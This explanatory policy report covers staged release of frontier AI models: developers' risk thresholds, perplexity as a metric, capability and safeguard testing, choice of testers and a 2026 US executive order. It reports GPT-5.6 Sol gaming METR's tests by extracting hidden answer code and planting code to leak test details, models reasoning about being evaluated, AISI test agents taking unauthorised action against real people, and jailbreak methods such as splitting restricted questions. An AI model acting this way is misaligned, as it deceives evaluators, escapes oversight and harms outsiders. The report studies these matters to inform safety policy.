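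xAI, the developer of Grok, looks at how models tend to behave. Its 2025 policy accepted a model for deployment if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. The figure is easy to check, but it is hard to see why it marks the boundary of acceptable danger.

Restricting which customers get access is a weak response to loss of control, because the developer's own staff use the model first. Giving the model to banks and software companies also connects it to valuable systems. Having fewer users makes monitoring easier, and the developer can shut down a small deployment quickly. But a model that fails this category needs containment inside the company before the developer considers which partners should have it.

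### Automated AI research

AI systems that do much of the work of AI research could produce more capable systems faster than people can develop safeguards for them. OpenAI fears its oversight practices would then not be enough to identify new risks, including risks to human control of the AI.

At OpenAI's High level, a model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. At Critical, the model can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of this. One is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The other is several months of improvement at five times the 2024 pace, so that a step as large as the one from OpenAI's model o1 to o3 takes, for instance, four weeks.

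Google DeepMind also has two levels. One applies when AI use has substantially accelerated AI progress from its historical rate. The other applies when a model can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. Anthropic's 2025 policy set its lower threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and its higher one at dramatically accelerating progress. That policy is no longer in force. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

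Staged release does little about the danger of automated AI research, because the developer can use the model for research without releasing it. Staging might slow the spread of the ability to other laboratories, but it would also leave the developer with exclusive use of a powerful research tool. OpenAI's guidelines for the High threshold in this category list only security controls, such as protecting the weights from theft, while those for biology and cybersecurity also require safeguards against misuse. A public rule could take the same approach to automated AI research, with duties that apply to internal use.

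### Where the lists agree and differ

The table compares the lists. The EU column refers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. In the Anthropic column, CB-1 and CB-2 come from the 2026 policy, and the other entries describe the 2025 version.

| Category | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
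| Cyberattack | High and Critical | No threshold, under investigation | One level | Included | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | CB-1 and CB-2 | One level, shared with nuclear and radiological | Included, with nuclear and radiological | Expert-level help, including for nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Loss of control | Research only | No threshold | Two illustrative levels | Included | Includes serious crimes without meaningful human oversight |
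| Automated AI research | High and Critical | Two thresholds | Two levels | Part of loss of control | No separate category |
| Harmful manipulation | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | One exploratory level | Included | No separate category |

The lists agree most closely on biological and chemical weapons. They differ on cyberattacks, and the difference could matter in court. The EU Code covers models that enable people to carry out large attacks, whereas SB 53's definition refers to a cyberattack by a model acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. An attack in which a criminal directed the model through every step would fit the EU wording much better than California's.

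Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code sets a numerical capability threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use. The EU Code calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

### The dispute over persuasion, fraud, discrimination and jobs

OpenAI's first framework included persuasion as a category. OpenAI removed it in 2025, explaining that many of the problems need solutions across society and that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It continued to ban political manipulation through its products and to investigate influence operations. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation because the document has a legal purpose, but in it OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

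The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that parts of the persuasion problem need a response from society, but argues that OpenAI should still track it. The post also includes a response from OpenAI's own model o3, which called the company's reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a research category.

A few developers include other harms. Meta's framework counts large-scale fraud as a possible outcome of cyber capabilities. It describes a model that runs entire scams, from winning a victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than such services cost on the black market. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere lists outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. None of the twelve policies compared in *Common Elements* lists job loss as a threat.

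The main argument for a short list is that staging can help with only some harms. A model might discriminate when an employer uses it to sort job applications, but fifty trusted partners in cybersecurity would probably never see this, because they would not use it that way. Job losses would come from ordinary, authorised use over years. A delay of two or three months might postpone some of them, but it would not give workers new skills or income. Long lists also lead to disputes over vague tests and give officials more grounds for holding back a model they dislike for other reasons.

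Critics of a short list can reply that OpenAI's criteria favour sudden disasters that are easy to test for. A million small frauds could do more damage than one large cyberattack without meeting SB 53's single-incident test. An influence campaign might also be impossible to remedy if people discover it only after an election. And developers have an interest in leaving out harms from the normal use of their products, because that use brings in their revenue.

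The objection is strongest for persuasion. A model that could reliably change the beliefs of millions of people would be dangerous as soon as it became public, and a restricted stage would give researchers time to study it. Evaluators should at least keep measuring this ability, so that a threshold is ready if evidence of the danger grows. Automated fraud could go in the cyber category, as in Meta's framework. Discrimination and job loss need laws on how employers and other organisations use AI, which would still be necessary even if every model went through staged release.

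### Why legitimate and harmful work look alike

Even for the categories that most developers accept, a capability threshold does not separate good uses from bad ones. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of creating a threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory processes. A vaccine researcher may also need to acquire a microbe, grow more of it and find out why an experiment failed. The researcher and an attacker may ask the model the same question but intend to do different things with the answer.

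In cybersecurity, legitimate and criminal uses of a model overlap in exploiting flaws in code as well as finding them. A security tester hired by a bank tries to break in as a criminal would, and often needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. A model that couldn't help criminals do this would therefore be of little use to testers.

It may be easier to draw a line in biology and chemistry than in cyber. xAI reported that it had identified critical steps towards chemical and biological weapons at which it could block a model's help, but was still looking for equivalent steps in cyber. Its rule for biology and chemistry was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal test. The rule depends on sorting questions into harmless and restricted in advance, but an attacker can split a restricted question into several that look harmless.

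Developers can also decide whether to grant access based on who the user is. OpenAI recognises "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, meaning that the model goes only to people who won't use it to cause the severe harm in question. A hospital's security team can show who it is and what it protects, which gives a developer better evidence than the wording of a request. This is the main reason to release a model to trusted partners first in categories where safe and dangerous work require the same ability. In those categories, a model can cross the risk threshold simply by becoming very good at biology or programming.

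### Perplexity as a general threshold

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that is not tied to any risk category. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He wanted them to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His proposal concerns the development of stronger models, but perplexity could in principle also help decide which models to release in stages.

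Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *pᵢ*, and the text has *N* tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*)

Lower log-perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for its old model GPT-3.5. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, so GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1. OpenAI measured the scores on a fixed snapshot of company code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI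 speed limit*.

Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as this score fell. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists his examples. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, OpenAI began to get answers to long-standing mathematical questions. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

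He concedes four limits of perplexity as a measure, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Developers use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also misses progress made after the initial training, especially chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

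Leaving out later training is an especially serious problem for a release threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. A limit set just below GPT-4's score could have missed most of that progress.

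O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that the score depends on how a developer divides text into tokens, so two equally capable models can get different results. Averaging over bytes instead of tokens would remove much of this problem, but developers would still have to agree on which text to use. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief similarly objected that laboratories' scores were not directly comparable.

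The measure also has supporters outside OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for limits on the pace of development, and Mowshowitz considers it useful for tracking one company's family of models, even if nobody can yet use it to compare companies. It may also catch models that become more capable through better algorithms, which a compute threshold can miss. But the proposal still lacks details needed to apply it. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters, that he also didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

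A more basic problem with using perplexity in a rule with separate risk categories is that it is an average over all the test text. Suppose that one token in a thousand concerns dangerous biology. A model could lower its log-perplexity on those tokens by a full point, which is a huge improvement, and its overall score would fall by only 0.001. OpenAI's test text is code, so it probably contains almost no biology. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a weapon, for instance if one developer had removed dangerous biology from the training data. The score also wouldn't reflect the quality of a developer's safeguards, because OpenAI measures it on the base model, before later training and without the filters that protect a public service.

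Perplexity could still help testers decide when to test a model more widely. If a model's perplexity is well below that of any model they have examined before, they have reason to look for more abilities, including ones nobody has listed yet. They would still have to test the model on specific tasks to find out whether it can break into a bank or help a novice make a pathogen.

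## How can a tester tell that a model has cleared a category?

A tester can clear a model by showing that it lacks a dangerous ability. For this capability clearance, the tester switches off the safeguards and tries to elicit the model's most dangerous performance. A tester can also clear a model that has the ability by showing that its safeguards keep users from reaching it. For this safeguard clearance, the tester leaves the safeguards on and tries to get past them.

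In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which passes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Because the underlying model is the same, a capability test run with all safeguards off could not clear one form and not the other. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and those safeguards were its whole case for releasing Fable 5 to everyone.

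### Testing with the safeguards off and on

Switching the safeguards off is hard because developers train refusals into the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that in several biology tests the company used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Its scientific weaknesses also seemed somewhat worse than the finished model's, which made Anthropic a little less confident in its conclusions.

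Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. In Fable 5.1, a first check monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to cyberattacks. A second model examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. On Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers consistently intervened, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The safeguard clearance is therefore a claim that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

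A real attacker would try to get around the classifiers. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that would defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief test.

Suppose, as a simplification, that skilled attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate. Even a thousand hours without a success is then compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with one jailbreak every 330 hours or so, which is about eight working weeks for one person. Anthropic has called full robustness "probably impossible" and wants to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough for it to notice them before anyone uses them widely, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT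 model after delayed rollout* (2026).

No model would ever be cleared under a rule that demanded unbreakable safeguards. The rule could instead require safeguards to withstand a set amount of expert effort, such as a minimum number of hours of attacks by a team with a given budget. The tester should also count how many harmless requests the safeguards block, since a developer could pass any attack test by making the model refuse nearly everything. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards broad, and at launch the safeguards sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

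### A laboratory trial in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory, using a safe substitute for weapon-making. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

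The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but chance could explain even that difference. AI users also tended to get further through the procedures before getting stuck. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful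 than any single AI model.

This result counts against very large effects, but it does not prove that the models were harmless. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a rule set its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success on a task, the trial could not have cleared even the models it tested, because its results are consistent with a doubling.

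The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Many participants struggled because the AI gave them wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which human experts averaged 0.221. The trial is a reason to doubt that such a score would mean equal success in the lab, but a tester can't use it to estimate the gap between test scores and lab success for a model released a year later.

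A trial like this is also too slow to base a release decision on. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the participants were still working, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Such a trial may be more useful for calibrating quicker tests, by showing which test scores correlate with real success in a laboratory.

A quicker method is to ask specialists how much the model helped them, but they can disagree widely. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. With panels this small, the choice of chemists could decide whether the model cleared the category.

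### A simulated network attack

Cyber tests are faster because the whole task takes place on computers. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes an attacker 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

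AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focused on the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. Clearing Mythos Preview because of the first Cooling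 Tower result would have been a mistake for a model with the same name a few weeks later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that some other early tests also used a weaker version than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. A clearance should therefore name the exact version tested, and the developer should release only that version.

The result also depends on how much computing the model is allowed to use. AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt on these networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker with a larger budget could get further. Ten attempts can also miss a real capability. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten about 11% of the time, but it would still be very useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

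The range can still reveal a danger in newer models, but it is becoming too easy for the strongest ones, which makes them hard to tell apart. AISI is therefore building networks with active defences. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the OpenAI model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in various targets, though it did not break into fully hardened ones. Given that result, a tester would clear Astra if the threshold concerned well-defended systems, but not if it concerned ordinary businesses, many of which do not have hardened systems.

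### A model that cheated on its test

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon" by giving it tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time and estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is relevant to whether AI could take over AI research, which involves long software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day.

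The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it planted code in its submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) got three very different results, depending on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
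| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

The right way to score cheating depends on what the tester wants to measure. Counting it as failure makes sense in a test of usefulness, because a customer who pays for working software doesn't want an answer obtained by cheating. In a danger test, however, breaking into the scoring system may be evidence of a dangerous skill. A release rule would have to specify the scoring method before testing began, because a developer who had seen the results would have an interest in choosing the method that gave the lowest score.

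METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference is reasonable, but part of the evidence came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

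An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was easier for METR to assess. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which was narrow enough to be informative. METR had already found that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was studying, and it judged the new model to be such an improvement. It also checked that OpenAI had not made risky changes to the model's design, its training incentives or what it could do in its surroundings. Extending an old clearance in this way saves time, but it becomes unreliable when a model improves sharply or the old tests can no longer measure the model's abilities.

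### Why clearance is weaker evidence than a finding of danger

A single successful takeover of a test network shows that a model can do it, but a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and budget it was given. Clearing a model is therefore partly a judgement about how hard the testers tried.

Small changes to a test's setup can affect the result. In one cyber test, Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.80 out of 16 stages in building an attack. The average rose to 12.61 when the testers' software prompted it to keep trying after it had stopped early. Drawing out a model's scientific abilities is harder still, and Anthropic considers it error-prone even for experienced researchers. After release, many more people will try many more approaches than any testing team could.

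People will also have tools that did not exist during the tests. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that appeared after their trial and make fewer errors with genetic sequences and laboratory protocols. They did not test novices with easier interfaces or automated laboratory equipment. Even a test with the strongest existing tools therefore needs a margin for better ones, but nobody knows how large it should be.

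Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. This matters most for loss of control, where the tester wants to know what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in. METR also warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Checking for this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers usually lack before a release.

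Findings of danger can be wrong too. A model that does well in an artificial test might fail in the real world, for example, against a network with defenders. Anthropic plans to retire one of its biology tests because it increasingly doubts that high-scoring designs would work. But a tester can examine a successful attempt and judge whether it would work outside the test. A tester can't check a finding of safety this way, because the model might have succeeded in an attempt that nobody made.

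### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Because of these uncertainties, developers often take precautions before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it is difficult to know with full confidence whether a model has crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It "conservatively treated" earlier models as having crossed it and applies the same protections to Mythos 5.1. Unnecessary protections inconvenience some users, but if a dangerous model has no protections, people could die before the developer discovers its mistake.

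This approach changes what a model must do to earn a capability clearance. It is no longer enough for the best estimate of its ability to be below the threshold. The highest plausible estimate must be below it too:

measured ability + margin of error < threshold

Suppose a rule set a threshold at a time horizon of 30 hours. By METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's best estimate of 11.3 hours is below that threshold, but its upper limit of 40 hours is above it. If the rule requires the upper limit to be below the threshold, less precise tests will clear fewer models. This gives developers a good reason to pay for better tests, but it can also delay the release of a harmless model because nobody has built a good test.

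Once a developer can't rule out danger in one model, it will rarely be able to rule it out in a stronger successor. Anthropic cites Mythos 5.1's greater general ability as a reason to treat it like the earlier models. It also says that once suitable protections are in place, it may spend less time deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. In biology, and probably in cyber, developers may soon be able to clear flagship models only by relying on safeguards.

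However, developers do not apply the principle to every threshold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, but admitted some uncertainty. It relied largely on experts' observations that the model rarely had original ideas, presented overoptimistic plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. The company also kept broader biology safeguards than it used on weaker models, so its precautions did not depend entirely on that judgement.

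On a test of harmful manipulation, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models were reaching the top of the test and the targets were simulated people. Those are real weaknesses in the test, but they don't show that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public anyway. If a staging rule had required developers to rule out danger in this category, Anthropic would have needed a better test or proof that the safeguards worked.

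### How errors add up

Because false alarms add up across categories, a small change in the accuracy of each test can greatly change how many safe models have to wait. For example, if four independent tests each wrongly held back 10% of safe models, the chance of a safe model clearing all four would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so about 34% of safe models would go through staging. If each test's error rate were 2%, that share would fall to about 8%.

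The easiest way to reduce these false holds is to raise the score at which a test holds a model back, but then more of the dangerous models will pass. Suppose safe models average 40 points on a test and dangerous ones average 60. On any one run, a model's score varies around its group's average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The first two rows of the table use this test with different cut-offs, and the third uses a more precise test with a standard deviation of 5. All the figures are again invented.

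| Test and cut-off | Safe models wrongly held | Dangerous models wrongly cleared | Safe models staged after four such tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise, hold above 52.8 points | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| Imprecise, hold above 60.5 points | 2% | 52% | 8% |
| Precise, hold above 50.3 points | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Moving the cut-off on the imprecise test avoids delaying many safe models, but the test then misses more than half of the dangerous ones. The more precise test makes fewer errors of both kinds. More attempts per model, better instructions and tasks closer to real attacks could all make a test more precise, but each takes time or money.

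The share of cleared models that are dangerous also depends on how common dangerous models are among those tested. If 20 of every 100 models tested are dangerous in a category, about 6% of those that clear the first test in the table are dangerous. The figure is about 12% with the higher cut-off and below 1% with the precise test. Dangerous models will probably become more common as frontier models become more capable, which would make a clearance from the same test less trustworthy.

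In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent across categories. Testers who use poor tools in every category may underestimate the model in all of them, and a single overcautious team might hold back the same safe models in every category. In the extreme case, where all four tests wrongly hold exactly the same models, 10% of safe models would be staged instead of 34%. But adding categories would then give little extra protection, because the tests would tend to miss the same models too. Using different teams and methods for different categories reduces this risk.

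### Who should run the tests

Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself, and an outside tester would struggle to reproduce some of its evidence. For example, Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.1 cannot replace its researchers mainly because they have used the model extensively in their own work and found that it fell short.

The main advantage of government testers is their classified knowledge, but Khan notes that US officials can't easily use it yet. They would need security clearances, cooperation between agencies and arrangements for sharing data, none of which exist in a form usable for testing AI models. Officials may also have to explain their decisions better than they have so far. Khaleej Times reports that the Trump administration approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6 after more testing and meetings with OpenAI, and that the White House did not respond to a request for comment.

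A government tester also has to keep its tests safe. AISI tests models with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and found that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October AISI described how it had changed its test security and said that work remained. Sending versions without safeguards to more testers would multiply this risk, which is a reason to prefer a few well-protected testing sites to a large market of assessors.

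Private testers can hire specialists quickly and may be freer from political pressure, but they currently depend on the developer for access, information and sometimes permission to publish. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

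A licence could fix some of this. It could guarantee the tester a minimum period of access, ban the developer from suppressing findings, and let a public body choose which tester examines which model. Developers could pay into a common fund, so that a tester would not lose income by holding back a client's model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that developers disclose before training who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Outsiders could then spot a rushed test before anyone relied on the result.

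Licences would not give testers the methods they lack. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improving AI, and that even cyber and weapons tests lack common standards. She also distinguishes audits from tests. The yearly audits in OpenAI's proposal would check whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

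The best choice of tester probably differs by category. Government testers are the natural choice for biological weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret, and they should at least confirm clearances in cyber. Licensed private testers could do more of the testing for automated AI research, which depends less on state secrets and more on scarce software expertise. In every category, the developer's results could be enough to hold a model back, since a company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that delays its product, but they should not be enough to clear a model.

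## Which rules and proposals govern staged release now?

No US federal law requires developers to release frontier models in stages. The closest thing to a national rule is a June 2026 executive order that lets developers volunteer their strongest models for a cyber review. Companies and members of Congress have proposed more binding rules, but Congress had passed none by the start of December 2026. State and EU laws on frontier AI mostly cover what developers must assess and disclose.

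### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave national security officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

A model whose capabilities pass a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can then do three things:

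- Ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners.
- Work with the government to select the trusted partners that will have early access.

The same section rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

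Like the conditional rule, the order lets a developer release a model to everyone at once if the model is below the threshold. But the order's only threshold is for cyber ability, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen would escape review if it scored below the cyber threshold. The benchmark also measures only what a model can do, and the order has no provision for clearing a model because its safeguards are good. Model C in the invented example would still be covered, even though its developer had blocked the dangerous ability in the public version.

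The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public waits after that. If the government had a model for 30 days and partners then had it for 60, general release would come on day 90. The order would also allow partners to have it for a year before general release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described government access for up to 30 days "before release", which a business customer could easily misread as general release.

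De Mooy points out that nobody has specified when the 30-day period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it runs out. A developer that thinks officials have taken too long can't rely on the order in court, because under its closing provisions it creates no enforceable right against the government.

The order sets some practical tasks for the restricted stage. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to check reported software flaws and coordinate patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The clearinghouse could provide the evidence needed if the restricted stage were set to end once certain flaws were fixed. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically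 requested money for the clearinghouse for the next fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Ninety days, fourteen days or thirty

Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its public release. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported that some AI companies had asked for 14 days, while a group of Republican politicians wanted potentially dangerous systems to require government approval.

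Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the reduction to 30 days a minor win for the industry. He considered the signed order otherwise substantially the same as the earlier drafts. The government still sets the standard for coverage and has a say in choosing the partners.

It is unclear whether the change shortened the public's wait. BGR compares the draft's 90 days with the signed order's 30 days before partner release, but ITPro, citing an Axios report, described the 90 days as ending with the public launch. If that is right, the draft's government and partner stages may both have had to fit within 90 days, whereas the signed order sets no limit on the partner stage.

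Thirty days is a defensible length for a cyber review. Testers can run a model against a simulated company network many times in a month, and METR reviewed Mythos 5.1 in 10 business days, although it relied mainly on Anthropic's own material. Fourteen days would leave little time to investigate a surprising result or repeat a test with better tools. But if the government later added biology to the framework, 30 days would be too short for a trial like the eight-week laboratory trial with novices, so testers would have to rely on quicker tests that predict real-world success less well.

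### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September, and when Conner listed open questions about it on 13 October. One is whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models, and the world would lose some of its best public evidence about them.

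Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August. Under the framework, the government asks for closed US models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought that SpaceX (the owner of xAI) and Meta might not have to take part. They also warned that developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

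If the threshold is relative to the best current models, it has two problems that clearer wording would not fix. The strongest model would always be covered, even if it were harmless. And a model as dangerous as Claude Mythos Preview was in April 2026 could fall outside the threshold a year later because rivals had overtaken it, even though it would be just as dangerous to a hospital with old software. An absolute threshold based on what a model can break into would avoid both problems.

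The framework exempts open-weight models. Ramkumar reported this for American models, and The Straits Times reported it for Chinese ones in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) gave a similar account in Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

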